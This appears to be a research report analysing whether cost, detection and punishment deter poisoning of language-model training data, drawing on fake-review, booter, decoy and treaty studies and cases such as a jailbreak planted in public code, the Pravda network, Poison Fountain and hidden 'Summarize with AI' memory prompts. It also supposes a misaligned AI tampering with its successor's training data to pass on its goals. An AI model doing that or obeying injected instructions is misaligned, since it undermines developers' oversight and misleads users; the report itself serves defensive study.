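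If each of the 6,300 web comments in the earlier poisoning estimate needed a newly verified account, verification would cost about $1,600 at the US price and $31,000 at the Japanese price. An attacker with an expected benefit of $5,000 would give up at the Japanese price but not at the US one. As in the earlier example of a $30,000 attack, even the Japanese price would hardly deter someone who has a 50% chance of gaining $1,000,000 and faces no sanction. Attackers could also pay less by reusing accounts or, if the site accepts foreign numbers, by using numbers from a cheaper country.

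### How many false ratings are worth buying?

*Attacking Recommender Systems* (Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre, 2007) applied a cost-benefit analysis to collaborative recommenders. It examined how the number of false ratings affects an attack's success, and proposed a way to calculate the attacker's gains after allowing for the attack's financial cost. On this analysis, adding another false rating is worthwhile only if it earns the attacker more than it costs.

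An invented example shows the reasoning. Suppose that x false ratings persuade a recommender to promote a product and bring in 1,000(1−e^(−x/500)) extra sales, each worth $5 to the seller. If a rating costs k dollars, his profit is

5,000(1−e^(−x/500)) − kx

The next rating adds about 10e^(−x/500) dollars in sales, so he stops when this equals k, at x = 500·ln(10/k).

| Cost per rating | Ratings planted | Extra sales | Profit |
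|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1,151 | 900 | $3,349 |
| $2 | 805 | 800 | $2,391 |
| $5 | 347 | 500 | $767 |
| $10 | 0 | 0 | $0 |

Doubling the cost from $1 to $2 cuts the number of false ratings by 30% but the extra sales by only 11%, because the seller gives up his least useful ratings first. A site that counted false ratings would therefore overestimate how much the higher cost protected its customers. The cost has to rise a long way to remove most of the distortion, and until then it mainly reduces the attacker's profit.

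An attacker who needs a fixed number of documents would respond differently to rising costs. If 250 documents are enough and 100 achieve nothing, as with the gibberish backdoor, he can't save money by planting fewer. He plants all 250 unless the total cost exceeds the expected benefit, in which case he plants none. Moderate cost increases that reduce the number of fake reviews might therefore have no effect on backdoors.

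### How long the effect lasts, and who moves elsewhere

Twitter's response to the 2013 study gives a rare view of sellers before and after their costs suddenly rose. The company suspended more than 95% of the suspect accounts, according to SC Magazine's *Twitter accounts created to spread spam malware are easy to create*. The researchers then bought more, and Threatpost's *Researchers Put a Dent in the Twitter Underground* reports that Twitter immediately suspended 90% of them. Some merchants temporarily stopped selling. Two weeks later the researchers bought another 6,800 accounts, and Twitter immediately suspended only 54% of them.

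If merchants still charged four cents and gave no refunds, a surviving account cost 40 cents just after the mass suspension but about nine cents two weeks later. Thomas and colleagues concluded that lasting disruption would require raising the cost of registration and checking for abuse at sign-up. Facebook groups that sold Amazon reviews also soon reappeared after Facebook deleted them.

There is also evidence that activity shifts between countries. By September 2025, after Russia banned registration through third parties, vendors had stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers, but those operating from Russia still sold numbers from other countries. The election figures also suggest that buyers switch countries when they can. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts display a phone number that reveals its country, so a campaign needs local numbers, and prices rose. On Facebook and Instagram,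 where an account registered in one country can be used unnoticed in another, the researchers found no link between elections and prices.

Displacement could also have affected the hotel study. If Expedia's booking requirement sent some fakers to TripAdvisor, the difference between the sites would overstate how many fake reviews the requirement prevented overall. Mayzlin and colleagues observed both sites at a single point in time, so they couldn't tell whether any fakers had switched sites.

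None of these studies measured the total amount of manipulation before and after a lasting increase in cost. The hotel estimates come closest to showing the size of the response, at about 5% of a hotel's reviews, but they mostly reflect what owners stood to lose if exposed rather than the price of posting. The evidence on price alone is that sellers work hard to bring it back down. This implies that price matters to sellers, but not that buyers would have stopped buying at the higher price.

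A poisoner of web data could probably switch sites more easily than a hotel owner. The owner has to post about particular hotels on sites that travellers read, while the poisoner can use any site that developers scrape. If one site starts to require a verified phone number, the poisoner can move to another that doesn't. Developers could counter this by giving less weight to text from sites where strangers can post for free, but they would also lose much of what honest strangers write there.

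## Do attackers hold back when they are more likely to be caught?

Nobody appears to have measured whether data poisoners attack less often when defenders are more likely to catch them. The hotel study couldn't separate the effect of risk from that of cost. Studies of people who break into computers or knock websites offline have come closer to doing so. Like many poisoners, these attackers can hide their identities and work from another country, but they usually find out much sooner whether an attack has worked.

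### Warning intruders

In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) ran two experiments with computers set up to be attacked. Once an intruder had broken in, the computer either displayed a warning banner or didn't. They recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers in the first experiment and 3,768 on 502 in the second.

The banner made intrusions significantly shorter, but it didn't reduce their number or make intruders leave immediately. Criminologists call it restrictive deterrence when offenders carry on but limit what they do. The banner did less to shorten repeated intrusions on computers with a fast internet connection, which are presumably more useful to an intruder. The payoff formula predicts this, since an attacker with more to gain will accept more risk.

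A later experiment by Testa, Maimon and two colleagues (2017) looked at what intruders did once inside a system. A warning banner had no statistically significant effect on whether they explored the system or changed file permissions, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. A warning may therefore shorten an intruder's visit without making it less harmful.

A poisoner who has broken into a company's storage may still have time to alter a dataset during a shorter visit. The banners also appeared only after the break-in, too late to deter it. A notice on a page where strangers submit data would reach a poisoner before he attacked, but these experiments didn't test warnings that early.

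### Decoys, and telling attackers about them

Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the Tularosa study. Professional security testers, whom organisations hire to find weaknesses in their networks, spent a day attacking a simulated company network of 50 computers. For about half the testers, the researchers added 50 decoys that responded to scans like real computers but that nobody could break into. They also told about half the testers, including some whose network had no decoys, that the network might contain deception.

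The analysis covered 123 testers in four groups of 28 to 35. The table gives the average number of successful attacks each tester reported and the average number of alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real computers. EternalBlue is a well-known Windows flaw that the researchers deliberately left open on several machines.

| Group | Successful attacks reported | EternalBlue alerts |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 8.4 | 3.87 |
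| No decoys, warning | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, warning | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Testers who faced decoys reported far fewer successes. Reported successes also fell, from 8.4 to 4.8, when testers were warned about decoys that didn't exist, but this difference was not statistically significant and could be chance. Some of these testers still blamed decoys for their failures, and one complained that the network "was filled with deception". On many measures, testers who faced decoys and knew there might be some made the least progress.

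Warning testers about the deception didn't make them more careful. They first contacted a decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for testers who faced decoys without a warning, and they set off about 60% more alerts. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned testers went looking for the deception. However, only 11 of the 30 warned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 who had no warning.

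These results suggest that defenders can publicise some defences without making them useless. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real computers for fakes. But the warning was vague, and a list of the decoys would have helped the attackers.

In the payoff formula, decoys lower the success probability s, raise the execution cost c by wasting the attacker's time, and can greatly raise the detection probability d. Every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real computer, so a security team watching for these alerts would have had some warning.

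Ferguson-Walter and colleagues measured how well the testers attacked, not whether the risk of detection would have deterred them. The testers had agreed to spend the day attacking the network and faced no punishment if the defences detected them. The researchers expect attackers to behave differently when the consequences are real. They also compared many outcomes and left out results that were not significant, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

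### A treaty that helps police work across borders

Real attackers face punishment if the police can reach them. The Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, was meant to make them easier to reach by getting countries to cooperate. *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) examined the treaty's effect on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working.

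Hui and colleagues studied attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Hui's university in Hong Kong, HKUST (2017), reports that 23 of these countries had signed the treaty, 12 of them with reservations about particular sections. Enforcing the treaty reduced attacks by 11.8% on average, and by up to 68.7% in countries that enforced it without reservations. Attacks did not decline in countries that enforced it with reservations.

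Attacks were more frequent in countries that made one of these reservations, which concerned preserving stored computer data for foreign investigators. The researchers concluded that attackers worry about international cooperation.

Attacks also increased in countries that did not enforce the treaty, apparently because attackers moved there, so the overall benefit is smaller than the difference between the two groups of countries. In a hypothetical example, two countries start with 100 attacks each. Attacks fall to 88 in the country that enforces the treaty and rise to 106 in the other. The difference between them is 18, but the total has fallen by only 6.

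Governments chose whether to join the treaty, which makes the size of its effect less certain. Hui and colleagues collected data on each country's other cybercrime laws, which helps separate the effects of those laws from the treaty's. But a government that joined may also have spent more on police or encouraged companies to improve their security.

The researchers also collected posts from a hacker forum, mostly written between 2008 and 2011. One user estimated that hackers had a 10–20% chance of a visit from the authorities in the United States and a 40–50% chance in Europe. Another wrote that "No one ever gets caught". One user recommended Canada for its friendly laws, but another listed it among the countries where hackers should be most careful. Several believed that police would do nothing if the victim was in another country.

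Hui and colleagues chose the posts to illustrate particular concerns, so the posts don't show how common each belief was. They do show that some attackers think about the risk of punishment and disagree widely about how large it is. If poisoners are similarly confused, a real increase in detection may take a long time to affect their decisions.

### Closing down attack-for-hire services

Anyone can pay a website known as a booter to carry out denial-of-service attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Police have tried to disrupt this market in several ways. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used a large network of sensors to count attacks. They estimated how many to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, allowing for long-term growth and seasonal changes such as the increase during school holidays. They found five periods when the number was well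 below this estimate.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger operation that began in December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 web domains belonging to the 48 largest booters. The seizures took about half of all active booters offline. A second wave in May 2023 seized 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had come back after the first wave.

| Event | Fall in recorded attacks | How long it lasted |
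|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentence over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentence over Mirai, an attack network of hijacked devices, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
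| First wave of the larger operation, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| Second wave, May 2023 | Minimal | – |

The booters recovered faster than the number of attacks did. After the first wave, 25 of the 48 returned, half of them within 19 hours. After the second, all 11 returned, with a median time of 42 hours. Operators also got newly registered domains working faster, in a median of two hours after the second wave compared with eight after the first.

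Customers were slower to return. The replacement sites got 80–90% less traffic than the old ones, even though most had very similar names. Vu and colleagues also found signs in online discussions that users felt less safe and that some operators had left the market. But attacks returned to normal levels within about six weeks, so many customers had presumably found other services. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited one seized site also visited another, which suggests that many customers already knew of alternatives.

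Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a blog post about the researchers' findings, says it would be a success if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of casual tools for teenagers. It recommends keeping the market unstable rather than hoping to destroy it in one operation. Police have continued to disrupt the market. SecurityWeek's *53 DDoS Domains Taken Down by Law Enforcement* reports another operation in the same campaign, involving authorities in 21 countries.

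### Fear, inconvenience or a change of method

Attacks can fall after a seizure for reasons other than fear of punishment. Collier and colleagues suggest that the publicity in December 2018 may have put customers off, but also that customers may not have been able to find a working booter. The FBI had closed two of the three largest. The third ended up with about 60% of the market, and attacks began to grow again in March when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

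Attackers can also switch to methods that researchers don't measure. From March 2019, the number of attacks detected by the sensors levelled off, while the running totals that booters publish on their websites kept rising. Collier and colleagues think booters were switching to attacks that the sensors couldn't detect. Anyone with only the sensor data might have mistaken the plateau for lasting deterrence.

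A British advertising campaign comes closer to isolating the effect of fear of punishment, because it didn't close any services. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency showed Google adverts to people in the UK who searched for booters, warning them that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets had been rising but stayed flat during the campaign, while attacks on US targets rose faster than before. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, but attacks began rising again soon after it ended. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

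A British court had also sentenced a teenager over vDOS just before the advertising campaign began, which may explain part of the campaign's apparent effect. The adverts may also have worked by telling people that using booter services is illegal, which many customers don't realise, but someone who secretly corrupts a company's training data probably already knows he is doing something wrong.

The link between the events and the falls is also uncertain. Collier and colleagues found the falls first, then matched them to events. They list about a dozen police actions, court cases and other events during those three years, so some matches could be coincidences. The 13 weeks after the HackForums closure also included an international police operation with 34 arrests, which may have prolonged the fall. The differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the seizure of Webstresser,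 for example, attacks fell in several countries but more than doubled in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation. Collier and colleagues think these extra attacks were revenge.

### Likely punishment or long sentences

The harshest sentences did not reduce attacks the most, which suggests that offenders did not care mainly about the length of prison sentences. In April 2017, a British court sentenced the operator of the booter Titaniumstresser to 24 months, later reduced to 21, but attacks did not fall significantly. After the vDOS defendant received a suspended sentence, attacks fell by 24% for three weeks. US courts sentenced creators of Mirai in September and October 2018, but attacks fell only after the second hearing, where the sentence was six months of home confinement and an order to pay $8.6 million.

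Collier and colleagues found that highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect on denial-of-service attacks. Takedowns of individual booters, the services that sell these attacks, had significant but short effects, and broader disruption had longer ones. This fits most of the evidence on ordinary crime, where the certainty of punishment seems to matter more than its severity.

But the booter evidence doesn't separate the certainty of punishment from its severity. A sentence also reminds people that police catch offenders, and a takedown removes a service as well as frightening its customers. There were also only a few court cases, and some got more publicity than others. The evidence suggests that longer sentences alone are unlikely to deter many booter customers, but it doesn't show that punishment has no effect.

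### How well the evidence applies to poisoning

Booter customers are much more casual than most of the poisoners who worry developers. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's IP address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. A few adverts might deter a teenager who wants to disconnect an opponent in an online game, but are unlikely to stop someone prepared to spend months planning an attack on a language model.

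Police also have less to shut down in a poisoning attack. A booter needs a public website so that customers can find it, while a poisoner can work alone. Police can disrupt the sellers of fake accounts, as Twitter did by suspending the accounts they were selling, but an attacker who posts on sites that require no account doesn't need those sellers.

Delay is a bigger difference. A booter customer sees within hours that a site is gone, whereas investigators may take years to discover a backdoor, if they ever do. As an invented example, suppose an attack costs $1,000 and immediately earns the attacker $500,000 on average. Investigators are certain to catch him and impose a $500,000 sanction, but he keeps his gains. If they catch him at once, he loses $1,000 overall. If they catch him after three years, and he values money 20% less for each year he has to wait, the sanction is equivalent to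 losing $256,000 today, so the attack is worth $243,000 to him even though he knows he will be caught.

Delay also makes short-lived deterrence less useful against poisoning. If developers collect data for a year, a six-week fall in poisoning may achieve very little, because an attacker can plant the same documents in the seventh week. An equally short fall in denial-of-service attacks still spares the websites that attackers would have hit during that time.

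The treaty study suggests that keeping records matters when discovery is slow. If a website deletes its logs after a month and a developer discovers the poison a year later, investigators may be unable to trace it. If the site is in another country, they also need that country to preserve the logs and hand them over. Attackers on the forum knew this, and some advised using computers in countries that would not cooperate with the victim's police.

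Attackers beyond the reach of the police may not respond to enforcement at all. After the seizure of Webstresser, attacks fell significantly in the United States, France, Germany and Poland, but not in Russia. These figures are based on where the victims were, but Collier and colleagues believe that attackers often choose targets in their own country. They say they would expect this difference given Russia's approach to extradition. A poisoner working for their own government would have even less reason to worry about foreign courts.

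A poisoner may also know little about how anyone would catch him, or whether anyone is looking. The Tularosa results suggest that uncertainty can waste an attacker's time when the defences are real, but they don't show whether it would deter him. Some people avoid risks they can't estimate, while others would reason like the forum user who had never heard of anyone being caught.

Employees are probably easier to deter than outsiders, because investigators can identify and reach them more easily. But none of these studies involved insiders, so this conclusion rests on the payoff formula and on research into ordinary crime.

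Developers could adapt the warning-banner experiments to study outside poisoners directly. A site that accepts data from strangers could tell a random half of its contributors that it screens submissions and reports offenders, then compare how much poison it receives from each half. The experiment would need a large site, because known attacks are rare. The site could also count only the poison it recognised, so if the notice led attackers to disguise their data better, the count would fall even if they planted as much as before.

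## Which attackers are not deterred, and what do known poisoning cases show?

A warning notice might deter a casual vandal, but it would do little to deter an intelligence agency. Banerjee and Aarne profile four kinds of attacker who might tamper with leading AI models: states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI systems (systems with goals their developers did not intend). They consider states the most likely to attack, and insiders and terrorists moderately likely. They don't profile activists or companies that manipulate models to win customers, but both appear among the known cases.

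The first five rows of the table draw on their profiles. The last two rows are inferences, as are the chances of identification and the choice of the most important term.

| Attacker | Likely benefit | Budget | Sanction | Chance of identification | Most important term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Military or political advantage | Very large | Diplomatic damage, retaliation | Uncertain | B |
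| Employee | Revenge, ideology, foreign payment | Small, but has access | Prosecution, dismissal | High | F |
| Executive | Personal power | Large | Prosecution, loss of position | Depends on who investigates | d |
| Terrorist group | Political or military aims | Small | Retaliation, prosecution | Moderate | c |
| Misaligned AI | Passing on its goals | Small, but has access | Retraining or shutdown | High if the developer logs its work | d |
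| Activist | Harm to AI companies | Small | Dismissal for some, little for others | Low if anonymous | B |
| Commercial manipulator | Extra sales | Small | Little at present | High | c |

### States and the people they recruit

A state may have so much to gain that the cost of an attack and the risk of being caught and punished hardly matter. Suppose a backdoor in a rival's military software is worth $1 billion to a state. The attack costs $10 million, has a 50% chance of being detected, and works half the time if undetected. (The figures in this section's worked examples are all invented.) To deter the state, the sanction would have to average $480 million per detected attack. If investigators could prove who was responsible for only one in ten detected attacks, the sanction for each proven case would have to be $4.8 billion. Doubling the cost of the attack would reduce the required average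 sanction only to $460 million.

Banerjee and Aarne point out that even states have a limited supply of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them) and may not want to use one on a minor target. They also think a state is unlikely to sabotage a model's general performance until AI matters more to weapons development. But states have sabotaged important technology before, using the Stuxnet malware against a nuclear programme and the Triton malware against industrial control systems.

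A state that recruits an employee can pay him for the risk. If he has a 50% chance of being caught, and being caught would be as bad for him as losing $5 million, he might want at least $2.5 million. Few people with a grudge would pay that much to act on it, but it is a small expense for a state that expects to gain hundreds of millions. The threat of prosecution therefore deters an employee acting alone more than one paid by a government. The threat still helps against states, because some employees would refuse any sum, and any employee they approach might report the offer.

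### Executives and AI systems

Executives have a lot to lose, but they may be able to hide what they do. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a sudden jump in AI capabilities, when an executive could gain enormous power before the company's rules caught up. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of what concentrated power without accountability can lead to. The threat of punishment didn't prevent those frauds, but these cases don't show how many other executives it deterred. Penalties can also fall on the company rather than the executives responsible. Volkswagen itself agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle US claims.

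If a model secretly loyal to an executive gave him enough influence over the government, he might escape punishment even after someone discovered the loyalty. Deterring him therefore depends on whether people outside his control can detect the attack before it succeeds.

A misaligned AI system might tamper with its successor's training data to pass on its own goals. Developers already use models to write code and want them to automate AI research, so a model could have many opportunities to do this using almost no resources. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time of their report probably could not do this but might soon be able to.

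A model that is caught can be retrained, modified or decommissioned, but these consequences may not deter a model that the developer is about to replace anyway. It's also unclear whether a model would weigh risks as the payoff formula assumes. Monitoring can still prevent the attack even if it doesn't deter the model.

### Terrorists and activists

Banerjee and Aarne expect terrorist groups to favour crude poisoning of public datasets because they have limited money and skill. The payoff formula leaves out budgets, but a group with $20,000 can't mount a $30,000 attack, however much it would gain. The threat of retaliation may do little to deter a group that is already fighting the US military, although it could deter one that has so far escaped attention. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that AI tools could give moderately skilled groups abilities that used to require a state's resources, so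 budgets may not limit these groups for long.

Activists are easier to study because some have announced what they are doing. In January 2026, the technology news site Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign to sabotage AI models by getting companies' web crawlers to collect corrupted training data. The campaign asks website owners to add links that deliver this data to the crawlers, which spreads the work among many volunteers.

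Detection doesn't necessarily take away an activist's benefit. If he wants to make life expensive for AI companies, he may count it as a partial success when they have to spend more on cleaning their data. Let G be the value he puts on causing that trouble. His expected payoff is then

s(1−d)B + G − dF − c

Suppose an attacker values the trouble he causes the developer at $50, taking part costs him $20, and he faces no sanction. He comes out $30 ahead even if the developer is certain to catch the poison.

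Some participants could face severe sanctions. According to *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which quotes The Register, the person who revealed the campaign works for a major US technology company and asked to remain anonymous. This person said other members worked for major US AI companies. If so, they chose a method that doesn't require them to access their employers' data, which would make them much easier to identify. The payoff formula would predict this choice, but the evidence for it comes from one anonymous source.

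October 2025 research by Souly and colleagues inspired the campaign by suggesting that a few hundred documents could be enough to poison a model. It may have encouraged the activists to overestimate their chances, because it left open whether a simple backdoor planted in pre-training would survive an assistant's post-training.

The reports are good evidence of Poison Fountain's existence and aims, but they don't show that it has damaged a model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that filtering makes commercial chatbots hard to poison, while specialised systems in hospitals and banks often use narrower datasets and have fewer checks. Activists could therefore do more harm to these systems than to the companies they want to hurt.

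Interest in poisoning has grown beyond one campaign. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group about poisoning, created in January, had 46,000 followers by August, though most of them may only be reading. The article also says that misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies, but this shows influence over search results, not training data.

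### Is there money in poisoning?

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that criminals would poison models for money, because simpler financial crimes are less trouble. The best scheme they can think of would require investment firms to rely on language models for trading signals. An attacker could then bias a model in favour of certain shares, buy those shares and wait for the firms to push up the price. But the attacker couldn't predict how much the model would affect trading and would have to time the purchases to match its release, and regulators might notice the unusual trades.

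*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* offers a more general reason why attacks that would work go unused. Florêncio and Herley observe that most internet users seem to escape harm each year, although their security has many weaknesses. If attackers always exploited the weakest point in each person's defences, far more people should be victims. They explain that someone who attacks millions of people has to cover the cost of all his attempts, including those that earn nothing, so an attack can lose money even when many of its potential victims would be profitable.

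Suppose a backdoored model has 10 million users. A thief could use the backdoor to steal $500 from one user in a thousand, but would have to spend $1 per user to find out which ones. Stealing from all 10,000 victims would bring in $5 million, but finding them would cost $10 million.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of users from attacks that take effort for each user. Planting a backdoor is the first kind, because one poisoned model can reach all its users, but making money from the backdoor may be the second. If the compromised model could search for valuable victims itself, at ten cents per user, the attacker would make $4 million.

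Some businesses already manipulate AI systems for profit, though not by poisoning training data. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prewritten prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links from email traffic and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, some of which gave health or financial advice.

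These instructions go into the memory of one user's assistant, where the user can find and delete them, and leave the model unchanged. Microsoft found that their effect varied between assistants and over time, but did not measure whether they increased sales. The report is therefore strong evidence that companies try this, but not that they profit from it.

The companies did almost nothing to avoid identification. Each prompt names the company it is meant to help, so attribution is easy, but the expected penalty is still close to zero. CSO Online's *Companies are using ‘Summarize with AI’ to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026) called the technique "currently legal", though this is a journalist's description, not a court's finding. Microsoft also removed the companies' names from its examples, which spared them embarrassment.

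The technique is also cheap, because companies can add the buttons to a website with free software instead of developing their own. Development costs slowed the mass attackers that Allodi and colleagues studied, but once somebody else has paid those costs, a small benefit may be enough to motivate an attack.

Banerjee and Aarne's judgement still seems right for criminals who could turn to ransomware, but it shouldn't be applied to marketers, who want only a slight bias in their favour. Marketers don't yet need to poison training data because they have easier ways to change a chatbot's answers without waiting for the next training run. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false web article about his own talent for eating hot dogs. Within a day, leading chatbots were repeating its claims, almost certainly because they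 had found the article through web search. If developers blocked these methods, some marketers might turn to training data.

### A jailbreak hidden in public code

Banerjee and Aarne report a successful poisoning case from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, then trained on it. This allowed users to bypass the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne stress that the researcher acted alone.

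The evidence that training caused this is weak, because the claim comes from a write-up that Pliny co-wrote. To confirm it, someone would have to find the text in DeepSeek's training data, or compare the model with one trained without that text. Until someone does, it remains possible that the text would have worked on a model that had never seen it.

Posting text in a public repository costs very little, and Banerjee and Aarne mention no punishment. Pliny's motive also seems to differ from that of most attackers in this report, since he publicised the attack himself. An attacker who wants credit only has to stay hidden until training is finished. After that, he benefits from being discovered, so better tracing of released models might encourage him. A pseudonym lets him take credit with less risk of punishment.

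### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, considers it almost certain that the network is meant to influence language models (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). Whether it has succeeded is disputed. Earlier investigations found that its articles influenced chatbots through web search. Developers can prevent this by blocking the websites, but training on the articles would be harder to undo.

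DFRLab found 37 of the network's English-language articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. This is good evidence that the articles are reaching a major source of training data. But each monthly crawl has about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl, they would make up 0.002% of it.

That is still 160 times the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor, but the 250 figure is a poor guide to how many articles the Pravda network would need. A backdoor trains a model to respond to an unusual trigger that appears nowhere else in its data, while propaganda about Ukraine has to compete with all the other text about Ukraine in the training data. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, the larger models also lost most of a planted preference after ordinary fine-tuning.

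DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from the network. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. It did test older material, by giving the model the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue word for word:

- The model reproduced almost all of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that made false claims about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023.
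- It reproduced nothing from a website belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It reproduced no articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms. Glassbridge's pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archived pages that DFRLab checked were empty. The model did reproduce a press release hosted on the network's sites, which loaded normally.

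These results suggest that the success probability s depends heavily on technical details that have little to do with defence. They also don't show a change in the views the model expresses, because a model can memorise an article without repeating its claims when asked about the subject.

DFRLab probably exaggerates when it says that retraining from scratch is the only remedy once a model has learned propaganda. Fine-tuning has weakened planted behaviour in several of the experiments described earlier, although it may not remove the behaviour completely.

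Public exposure doesn't seem to have discouraged the network. Several organisations have investigated it, but DFRLab says the network has only increased its output. Its articles also reach human readers and search engines, so it might keep publishing them even if it were certain that developers would filter them out. Trying to poison training data therefore takes almost no extra money or effort.

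### Is catching a principal once enough?

Some people who study secret loyalties argue that developers need to catch each principal only once. A loyalty has to serve somebody, so discovering it should point to whoever planted it. The developer can fire an employee who planted one, the authorities can prosecute him, and other AI companies can refuse to hire him. The developer can then retrain the model with more confidence. Misalignment that arises by accident has no culprit to remove, and the next training run may produce the same problem.

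The argument is strongest for an employee who could otherwise keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of detection and works half the time if undetected. Without exclusion, he will eventually succeed if he can afford enough attempts. Let a be the probability that detection leads to his exclusion. His chance of succeeding before that happens is

s(1−d)/[s(1−d) + ad]

If detection always leads to exclusion, this is 33%. If it does so only one time in five, it is 71%.

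Investigators may also rule out the wrong person. A model that favours a politician might have been poisoned by the politician, by a supporter acting without his knowledge, or by an enemy who wanted to create a scandal. The enemy benefits if the model's loyalty is discovered, so better detection could make the attack more attractive to him. Investigators therefore need evidence beyond whom the model favours, such as access logs.

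Catching the employee who altered the data may not stop whoever directed them either. A state can deny involvement and recruit someone else. Supporters of the deterrence argument accept that deterrence works less well against states, which are hard to prosecute or keep out of a network, but say that attribution still has consequences for them. Deterrence also works poorly against an executive who controls the investigation. A single undetected success could be enough if the poisoned model helps train its successors and passes on its loyalty.

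### Why so few known cases?

These cases are too few and too poorly documented to show how often people poison training data. Known cases might be rare because attackers fear being caught, because hardly anyone is interested, or because most attacks go unnoticed. The table shows how each explanation could account for exactly two known attacks.

| Explanation | People interested | Share who attack | Attacks | Share discovered | Known attacks |
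|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence works | 1,000 | 0.4% | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Few people are interested | 8 | 50% | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Most attacks go unnoticed | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 1% | 2 |

A count of known attacks can't distinguish between these explanations, although they have very different implications for a developer.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. Pliny and Poison Fountain's organisers sought publicity, the Pravda network publishes on open websites, and the companies in Microsoft's study put their names in the prompts. All seem to have had little to fear from exposure, which fits the payoff formula. But attackers with more to fear would also hide better, so their absence from the known cases doesn't show that the risk deterred them.

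Incident databases may not be enough to answer this question. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, appears to confuse the number of prompts Microsoft found with the number of companies. Counting entries with "poisoning" in the title would also mix attacks on assistants' memories with attacks on training data.

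Searching the data directly, as DFRLab did, can reveal attempts that failed or that nobody reported. But DFRLab already knew which websites to look for, and such a search would miss text that an attacker planted on ordinary websites.

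## Where should a defender spend to deter the most?

A developer can't tell from the known cases how many attackers there are, but she still has to decide which controls to buy. To deter an attacker, a control has to lower his expected payoff enough that attacking is no longer worthwhile.

In this example, which again uses invented figures, an activist and an insider each spend $1,000 on an attack. Each attack has a 20% chance of detection and, if undetected, a 50% chance of success. The activist values success at $5,000 and faces no sanction. The insider values it at $1,000,000 and would lose $500,000 if caught.

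| | Activist's expected payoff | Insider's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No new control | $1,000 | $299,000 |
| Execution cost rises to $3,000 | −$1,000 | $297,000 |
| Detection probability rises to 0.5 | $250 | −$1,000 |

The higher execution cost takes $2,000 from each attacker, but only the activist gives up. Better detection stops only the insider, who now faces an expected sanction of $250,000 instead of $100,000 and is also less likely to get the benefit. The developer would have to catch more than 60% of attacks to stop the activist through detection alone, or raise the cost of an attack to about $300,000 to stop the insider through cost alone.

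Controls that don't deter anyone can still prevent some attacks from succeeding, so the defender should count prevention as well as deterrence. Suppose a successful attack by the insider would cost the developer $10 million. At a detection probability of 0.2, he succeeds 40% of the time and she expects to lose $4 million. Raising the probability to 0.45 doesn't deter him, but it cuts her expected loss by $1.25 million, to $2.75 million. Raising it another five percentage points, to 0.5, makes him stay away and saves the remaining $2.75 million, more than twice what the first 25 points saved.

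Further increases gain the defender nothing against this insider, but some margin is sensible, as with inspection rates, because she has to guess how much he values success.

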